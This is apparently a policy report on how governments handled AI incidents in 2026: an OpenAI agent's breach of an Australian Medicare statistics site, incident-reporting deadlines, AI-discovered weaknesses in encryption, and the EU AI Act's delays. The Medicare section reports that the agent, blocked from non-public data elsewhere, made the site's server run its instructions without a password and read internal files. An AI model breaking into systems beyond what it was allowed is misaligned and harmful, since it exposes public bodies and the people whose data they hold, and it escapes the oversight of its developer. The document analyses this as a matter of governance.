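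In April, by contrast, ministers without access to Mythos Preview could still tell banks to repair their systems. An organisation has time to act usefully after a sudden cut-off only if it has prepared for one. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every system that might call a restricted model, including tools that do so indirectly or switch to the newest model automatically. It also advised them to check a replacement against their own rules and contracts before rerouting work to it.

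Public bodies could do the same at modest cost, and practise the switch on an ordinary working day. This would protect routine services better than it would protect cyber-defence, where the replacement might be months behind the lost model. Many European politicians called that week for models of their own, but those would take years to build.

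## The breach of an Australian health data portal: a government told months later

On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order against Fable 5, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) OpenAI notified the agency that runs the site on 10 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach about nine days later. The harm was small, but for almost three months nobody in the Australian government knew of the breach, so the government could make no decision about it.

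### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another public body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of some internal files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models may also have got into three other government systems.

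Information Age took its dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian's reporting, adds the dates when Australian officials contacted the country's signals intelligence agency and OpenAI.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
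|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
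| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know either. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took another 29 days to write to Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a full report, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

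The email went to an inbox that members of the public use to report security flaws. Staff check it once a day. OpenAI had more direct contacts in the government. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that a year earlier an OpenAI representative was writing directly to an official there about press quotes for the company's new Australian office. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

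The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Services Australia began checking the report on Monday 14 September and was already strengthening the site's security that day, which is a respectable response to an ordinary software flaw. But its staff were slow to see that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government system unprompted, and that ministers would need to know. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) carried out afterwards, found that the procedures worked well for malicious hackers but could not identify a novel incident of this kind. OpenAI's email probably made the incident harder to recognise, because it described a "security vulnerability".

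Australia depended on OpenAI partly because Services Australia had also failed to notice an intruder on its own server. In 2024 the national auditor had found the agency unprepared for a significant cyber incident, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Better monitoring might have caught the intruder in June, though the agency might still have needed OpenAI to explain what it was.

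The Australian government knew about the general danger of AI-powered attacks but still didn't learn of this breach until months later. On 23 June, four days after the breach, Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported that Australia had joined other countries in warning about such attacks.

Pre-release access would probably not have helped either. The breach happened while OpenAI was training a model for internal use, without the safeguards it puts on public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Unlike the model in the hospital example, this one did its damage before any launch, so testers who receive a model shortly before it goes on sale would have come too late or never have seen it.

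### What Australia did next

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where it was still 23 September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The tabled messages show that his officials had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

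OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), calling the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Albanese replied that the company had been constructive since the news came out. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company also admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

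The government's quickest policy measure was to order its departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems. It had done so by 29 September, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). This was a sensible first step because it needed no new law and would help against any attacker. In October, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

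On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

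The review also suggested a new criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Some Australian experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. He called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects "minor", and said a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious.

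Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Nobody outside the government could check this at the time, because ministers had published only the recommendations. Albanese cited national security for withholding the rest. The full text calls the existing procedures well designed for malicious attacks, but it also finds that agencies did not share information well enough and predicts more incidents like this one.

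By early December, Australia had announced a regulator but not created it, and it planned to introduce the legislation in 2027. The November plans are not yet a substantive response by Liu's test.

### Would a reporting deadline have reached Canberra sooner?

Ordinary data breach rules help little in a case like this, because they require the attacked organisation to report, and Services Australia did not know it had been attacked. The developer of the attacking model did know, and California and the European Union have both written reporting deadlines for developers.

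California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives frontier model developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

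But the Medicare breach would almost certainly not have qualified. The act covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers harm from an AI cyberattack only if the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, but nothing in the public record suggests that this happened in the Medicare case. Even when an incident qualifies, the act allows the office to pass the report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not require anyone to inform a foreign country.

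The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI signed, sets the deadlines. It gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines are for a first report, and the details can follow later. That is a good answer to OpenAI's reason for waiting, since a company can send a warning before it has finished investigating.

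With a five-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. But a lawyer could argue that a breach of a statistics site with no known loss of personal data was not "serious", or that the rules did not cover a model the company never put on the European market. The report would also have gone to the European Commission. The act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have confidentiality arrangements with it, but Australia could not have counted on hearing promptly, if at all.

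So the Australian government would not reliably have learned of the breach sooner under either set of rules. An Australian law with a five-day limit could have cut up to 24 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because such deadlines start when the company discovers an incident. To shorten that period, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting with time limits, including for "misaligned behaviour", which would cover more than cyberattacks. It also recommends encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, to gain more influence over them. A company with staff and customers in the country has more reason to take an Australian fine seriously.

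Where a company sends its report matters as well as how soon it arrives. A report that arrives within five days is faster than OpenAI's was, but if it goes to an inbox for the public, somebody still has to recognise what it is and tell a minister.

### The American channel with China

In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, Axios reported. Little is publicly known about how the channel works, including which incidents qualify, how quickly one side must inform the other and who answers.

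A channel of this kind could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well suspect the American government, and a quick explanation would be valuable. But Washington can explain only what it knows, and in the Medicare case OpenAI itself had no record of the breach for weeks. The channel therefore depends on the same reporting by companies that Australia lacked. Because it is bilateral, it also gives Australia and other middle powers no right to a warning.

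### Does progress need a crisis?

In the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only in a crisis. The United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, international bodies cannot enforce anything, and middle powers fear losing access to the technology. A crisis can weaken these objections by making inaction look worse than agreement. The paper's examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish for a crisis, and warn that one often produces bad rules if nobody has prepared.

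Before the breach, the Australian government had scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts, a decision that Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticised in March in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* set out an approach that relied on existing laws and regulators, advised by a new AI Safety Institute. Less than seven weeks after telling the public about the breach, ministers promised a regulator with penalties.

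But the change of direction had begun earlier. In April the country's financial regulator threatened to act against banks and insurers with weak cyber defences, amid concern about Claude Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). On 15 July Albanese declared an end to the case-by-case approach and promised an AI office in his own department, as FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reports. The agent had already been inside the Medicare site by then, but the government did not learn of it for another eight weeks. A Greens senator responded to the July plan by calling for an independent regulator, according to The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*.

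The breach made an existing plan stricter. By 25 September the government was considering making breach reporting mandatory under the laws it planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), and by November it had added the regulator and the possible criminal offence. The July plan may itself have been partly a response to the alarm over Mythos, in which case Australia acted after each of two shocks, as the Chatham House argument would suggest. But FBC News attributes that plan to months of pressure from industry and campaigners, and neither shock was on the scale the Chatham House paper describes, such as frozen financial markets or autonomous weapons that set off a war.

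Australia is also an incomplete test of Wilkinson and colleagues' argument, which concerns agreements between states. A single government can regulate companies that do business on its territory without waiting for the United States or China. No international agreement followed Albanese's speech at the United Nations, as we would expect from the paper's argument after an incident that did so little harm.

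The case is better evidence for the paper's advice on preparation. The agency's security team and other existing parts of the response were working within a day or two of someone opening the email. But OpenAI had no duty to report and no designated person to call, and the government had no rule for when to tell the prime minister. The government could have chosen a contact and written that rule in an afternoon, before any crisis, at almost no cost.

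## New attacks on encryption, late 2026: days to assess, years to replace

With encryption, the delay comes at the end, when organisations have to replace what they use, whereas in the Australian case most of it came before the government knew that anything had happened. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by AI, on the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, and a panel of cryptographers published its assessment the same day. Two days later, American officials revealed that AI companies had privately reported other weaknesses, in encryption already in use. Experts and officials responded to both by telling organisations to keep replacing their older encryption, which will take until at least 2030 on current official timetables.

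### The encryption that needs replacing

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which would take an impractical amount of calculation to work out from the public one. Digital signatures also use such pairs of keys, for instance to let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. To break RSA, a widely used method, an attacker would have to recover two huge prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem and need much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later if someone does. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that should be hard even for a quantum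 computer. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024.

The two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position. The grids have extra algebraic structure, which makes both standards more efficient but might also help an attacker.

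### The lattice results of 30 November

Claude Mythos Preview had already discovered an attack on a related scheme, HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), the model worked for about 60 hours, and its attack cut the estimated work of breaking one version of HAWK from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement. But Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, so they had had weeks to check the mathematics (qtonicquantum newsletter).

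The November results concerned the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic sent its papers to several cryptographers on 16 November. Fourteen days later, their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), and the papers came out at the same time.

The main result is an attack for quantum computers whose cost grows unusually slowly as the lattice gets larger. If *n* measures the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time is

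$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

Cryptographers had hoped that the cost of an attack would grow closer to exponentially. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, an exponential cost of 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while a cost of *n* to the power log₂ *n* rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures only illustrate growth, and the attack's actual cost has much larger exponents. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, the panel put that cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the slow growth in *n* does not directly apply to them.

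The panel concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards but will probably improve soon. It recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

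On 3 December, three days after publication, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned switch, starting with critical systems.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, and two other federal cyber bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to new encryption at once. The NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*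 (2026).

The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the warning was about a separate discovery, not the lattice papers as many people had assumed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new, valid and "not in the same ballpark". The centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

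On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption concerned | Post-quantum standards | Some encryption now in use, but not the post-quantum standards |
| Found by | An Anthropic model | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
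| Who can check the work | Anyone | The companies, and the officials and experts they have briefed |
| Assessment | No practical attack, but improvement likely | No immediate and widespread threat |
| Advice | Continue the switch | Speed it up |

Officials have not named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's guidance that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The guidance tells operators to remove several such methods, but none of them is currently approved for the government's most sensitive networks, so their inclusion proves little. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security specialist Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers call a method broken once an attack beats its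 promised security, even if the attack is impractical.

The two official descriptions are compatible, since a weakness can be serious for state secrets and irrelevant to ordinary bank accounts. But the public had little information, and Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to calm things down.

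### Fourteen days against four years

None of the main government deadlines had moved by 7 December, although NIST had promised an earlier date for retiring older algorithms.

| Who | Deadline for switching | Effect of the December warning |
|---|---|---|
| American government | 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems; 2035 for everything | Dates unchanged so far; NIST is revising its retirement schedule |
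| Britain | End of 2030 for the highest-priority systems | Unchanged, but Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier | Brought forward from several years away |

President Trump set the American dates in an executive order in June 2026, according to Matishak and Martin. CyberScoop reported that the older retirement plan was expected to formally deprecate methods such as RSA by 2030.

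From 30 November 2026 to the end of 2030 is 1,492 days. The panel took 14 days to assess the lattice results, so assessment makes up less than 1% of the total:

$$\frac{14}{14 + 1492} \approx 0.9\%$$

Replacement, the last term in the formula for response time, accounts for almost all of the total. An instant assessment would have saved two weeks, while finishing the replacement a tenth faster would save about five months. We do not know how long the assessment of the unpublished weaknesses took, because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery, but even 60 days would be only about 4% of the total.

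The deadlines are a rough guide to how long the work has to take. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish within about seven months, but they are rich software companies that can change most of their own systems. A government has to find every place where it uses encryption, including in equipment it cannot update, and coordinate with everyone it exchanges encrypted data with. NIST officials told CyberScoop that staff losses had set back their work on the switch.

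The easiest part of the replacement is already well advanced. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and users of reputable services with automatic updates get it without doing anything. But a few large companies carry much of that traffic, so the figure is a poor guide to how many hospitals, factories or town halls have replaced old systems.

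Soghoian warns that a rushed switch to new encryption would be more expensive and could knock important systems offline. A government that starts with its most sensitive systems can switch those quickly and still test the rest properly.

### When the window closes

For secret messages, a government can be late years before anyone breaks the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *m* be the years until the switch is complete, *s* the years for which a message must stay secret, and *a* the years until an adversary can break the old method. Some messages are at risk if

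$$m + s > a$$

Suppose a foreign ministry will finish replacing its encryption in four years, its cables must stay secret for ten, and an adversary will have a working attack in 12. Four plus ten is 14, so the ministry will finish two years too late. If the adversary records cables sent during the last two years of the switch, it will be able to read them while they are still sensitive. Faster work in 2031 could not protect those cables, because the adversary would already have copies.

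Signatures are different, because an attacker can't forge one until they have a working attack. This is a good reason to replace key exchange first, as the American timetable does. But a forged signature on a software update could let an attacker into many systems at once, so the second deadline, for signatures, is almost as important.

The unpublished weaknesses make *a* harder to estimate, since exploiting them may not require a quantum computer. If another developer can repeat the discovery, the relevant interval is the lag between leading AI companies and their rivals. For hacking, AISI estimated that lag at four to seven months. If the same lag applied here and the attack were practical, a rival could have it by the middle of 2027, more than three years before the British and American deadlines. Both conditions are uncertain, because mathematical discovery may spread at a different speed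 from hacking skill, and Whitehouse's remarks suggest that only a few states could carry out the attack.

The American government is trying to gain time through secrecy. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions.

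Withholding the details of a known attack is easy to defend while organisations replace the encryption it threatens, but a long pause in the search for new attacks is harder to justify. Soghoian argues that foreign companies will do the research anyway, and one of Reuters' sources noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months when some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. The NSA's first look would also let an agency that breaks codes control when other governments learn that their own codes are weak.

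### Why the experts could answer so quickly

The review panel was new. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November. But its members were established specialists who had been reading Anthropic's papers for almost two weeks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 of them, at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany, France and the United States. NIST also had permanent staff who had spent years choosing the standards.

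The standards were also public, so the panel could compare the attack with exact specifications and years of published attempts to break them. And because the switch was already under way, NIST could respond by telling people to speed it up, without first designing a policy or persuading anyone that the old methods needed replacing.

Many of the same experts were available that week, but without a paper to examine, they could not assess the unpublished weaknesses for the public. As Soghoian understands it, those who had seen the details had promised to keep them secret. Outsiders had only a list of algorithms to interpret.

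The lattice results were an easy test in one respect, because the attack was too far from practical for anyone to have to change plans. If it had broken ML-KEM, NIST would have needed a replacement standard, and organisations that had just switched would have had to switch again. To prepare for that, the panel recommends using two schemes with different mathematical foundations together, so that an attacker must break both, and asks NIST to standardise more alternatives.

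### What a smaller state can borrow

A smaller state can adopt NIST's standards, follow Britain's timetable and read the panel's assessments for free. It can also encourage its own cryptographers to join such a panel, which costs far less than building an institute to match the NSA. Without classified American briefings, it still knows the most important thing to do, because the public advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak, but it cannot put its most exposed systems first. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests older methods with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

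The state has to do the replacement itself. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to build systems that let engineers change the encryption without interrupting the service. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends the same approach as part of the switch. A government can start by listing where it uses encryption and who can change it. It can also agree now that a warning from NIST or the panel about a particular standard will trigger an order to replace it, as the prepared government did in the hospital example.

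This flexibility matters even more for a country that borrows its standards, because a flaw in ML-KEM would affect every government that had copied the American choice. The cheapest step is for a ministry to require post-quantum protection in every new equipment contract. Each machine it replaces then shortens the switch, and the NSA warns that equipment bought without this protection may need costly replacement later.

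## The European Union's AI Act: a law overtaken while it was being made

The European Commission proposed a broad law on AI in April 2021. Unlike governments that are replacing their encryption, which can copy finished standards, the European Union had nothing to copy, and the technology changed several times before legislators agreed on a text. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. Its main rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply in August 2026, but days before that deadline the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

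### From proposal to postponement

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for models that could do many different jobs. This omission is understandable because the best-known such model, OpenAI's GPT-3, was then used mostly by developers and researchers.

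OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position six days later. Member states had been discussing general-purpose systems for about a year, but the Council's text left most of the details for the Commission to decide later. Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but in December the negotiators agreed on binding rules. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

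| Date | Step | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | GPT-3 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | GPT-4 Turbo; Google had announced Gemini Ultra two days earlier |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
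| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-5 followed five days later |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments | Gemini 3 Pro, one day old |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments enter into force | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 |

At the first of these dates, a leading model could write a passable essay. By the last, AISI had seen models take over simulated company networks without human help.

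The European Commission set out its amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved several dates and added a ban.

| Rule | Original date | Date since the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
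| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to check that they do. The arrival of ChatGPT does not explain it, because the postponed rules were the ones the Commission had designed in 2021, while the rules for general-purpose models, which were added later, kept their date. The act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, and its high-risk rules will take another 40 to start applying.

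Even then, many systems will be exempt. If a company has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, more than nine years after the proposal.

The amendments to the act took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the original act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. That deadline clearly helped, and postponing a duty is easier to agree on than creating one. But the package also created the new ban and gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies, so the EU can pass substantive rules in eight months when it has to.

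### Which parts of the act coped

Classifying AI by use has aged better than its critics suggest. Using AI to reject job applicants raises the same problems of bias and accountability whether the model dates from 2021 or 2026. The requirements for such a system do not depend on how the model works, so a better model does not make them obsolete.

But the categories miss dangers that come with the model itself. Schwab and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model gains its capabilities in training, and every system built on it inherits them. A model that can break into a hospital network can do so even if every customer bought it to write letters. A regulator that looks at one use at a time may never see the danger, so the late additions were necessary.

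Those additions required a way to identify the most dangerous models. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, so it can tell whether the rules apply without waiting for test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns, however, that thresholds draw attention to what regulators can measure, even when the measurement captures only part of the risk.

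The threshold also loses accuracy as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, as an illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that needed 10²⁵ operations when the act was signed in June 2024 would need only a tenth as much after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

or by about July 2026. A new model could then have the capability that worried legislators and still fall well below their line. Meanwhile, rising budgets push more models over it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. And, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted, the threshold ignores the extra computation that newer models use when they answer.

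Legislators foresaw some of this. The Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It can also change the threshold or extend the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the original law. This avoids a new round of legislation, but once the Commission has consulted experts and written the text, Parliament and the Council still have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the Commission began drafting on the day a dangerous capability appeared in a closed model, a model with that capability might well be free to download before the new rule took effect. Designating individual models would be the better choice in an emergency.

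The list of banned practices has no such shortcut, so the ban on sexual images needed a full amending law. The preamble to the amendments says that the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for the ban, but many women and children had already been victims by then.

The most detailed rules for frontier models are in the code of practice of July 2025. It covers loss of control and help with biological weapons, and companies and officials can revise it without legislation. But it binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to. Even companies that sign are not legally presumed to comply with the act. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The law firm Cobalt reports that a separate voluntary code on marking AI-generated content was ready for the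 August 2026 deadline. The formal standards for high-risk systems were not ready by then, so the voluntary code kept pace better, as Marchant would have predicted.

Binding rules did not give European officials early access to the newest models either, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was not testing a Mythos model until September 2026. The act allowed fines for developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's launch.

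### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Most middle powers have copied less of the AI Act than its reputation suggests. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 states, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and Switzerland. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning and monitoring dangerous practices, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no provisions in an area only after a complete search, and outside experts checked the results.

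They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Only 22% of the provisions, or about 84, are in binding law.

| Area | What the 20 jurisdictions have | Binding duties on developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 16 have at least one provision | EU and South Korea |
| Testing and verification | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions, 6 of them binding | EU and South Korea |
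| Bans | 127 bans: 90 on a use, 24 on a capability, 13 on an outcome | About a fifth of the capability bans are binding, though not all of them concern developers |
| Incident reporting | 27 provisions; half the jurisdictions have none of their own | EU only |

(The paper's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to test their models. Its detailed findings include one in South Korea's AI law, which the table follows.)

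Several jurisdictions use the older part of the AI Act, its classification of high-risk systems, but none has adopted its separate category of general-purpose models by name. Only five of the 20 binding laws and regulations, where a definition would have legal force, define general-purpose AI or something like it, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents.

Many states have set up institutes to test models without first requiring anyone to submit to the tests. Of the 11 jurisdictions with such an institute, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. Britain's AISI, for instance, could publish a worrying result but could not order a company to change its model, and it had no legal remedy when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it access.

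These counts are a weak guide to what happens in practice. One long section of a law counts as a single provision, so a jurisdiction with many short guidelines can score higher than one with a strict statute. The researchers based their four areas partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They also left out defence and national security. Non-binding rules can have real force too. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

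Financial regulators are the best example of this. They already supervise the firms they write to, so a bank that ignores their guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. Canada's bank regulator could therefore warn banks about Mythos within 22 days, using powers it had long before AI became a concern. But this route reaches only the banks, and none of the enforceable sectoral provisions in the study applies to a developer's own model.

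### Does AI need its own laws?

Some lawyers would prefer a response like the Canadian warning to an AI statute. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that since the printing press, societies have greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. Lawmakers cannot know how a technology will develop, so they write detailed rules that soon stop fitting. Large companies help shape those rules and can afford to comply with them, while smaller rivals struggle. Dickinson would mostly rely on existing general law, such as contract, fraud and negligence, and let judges apply it to new cases.

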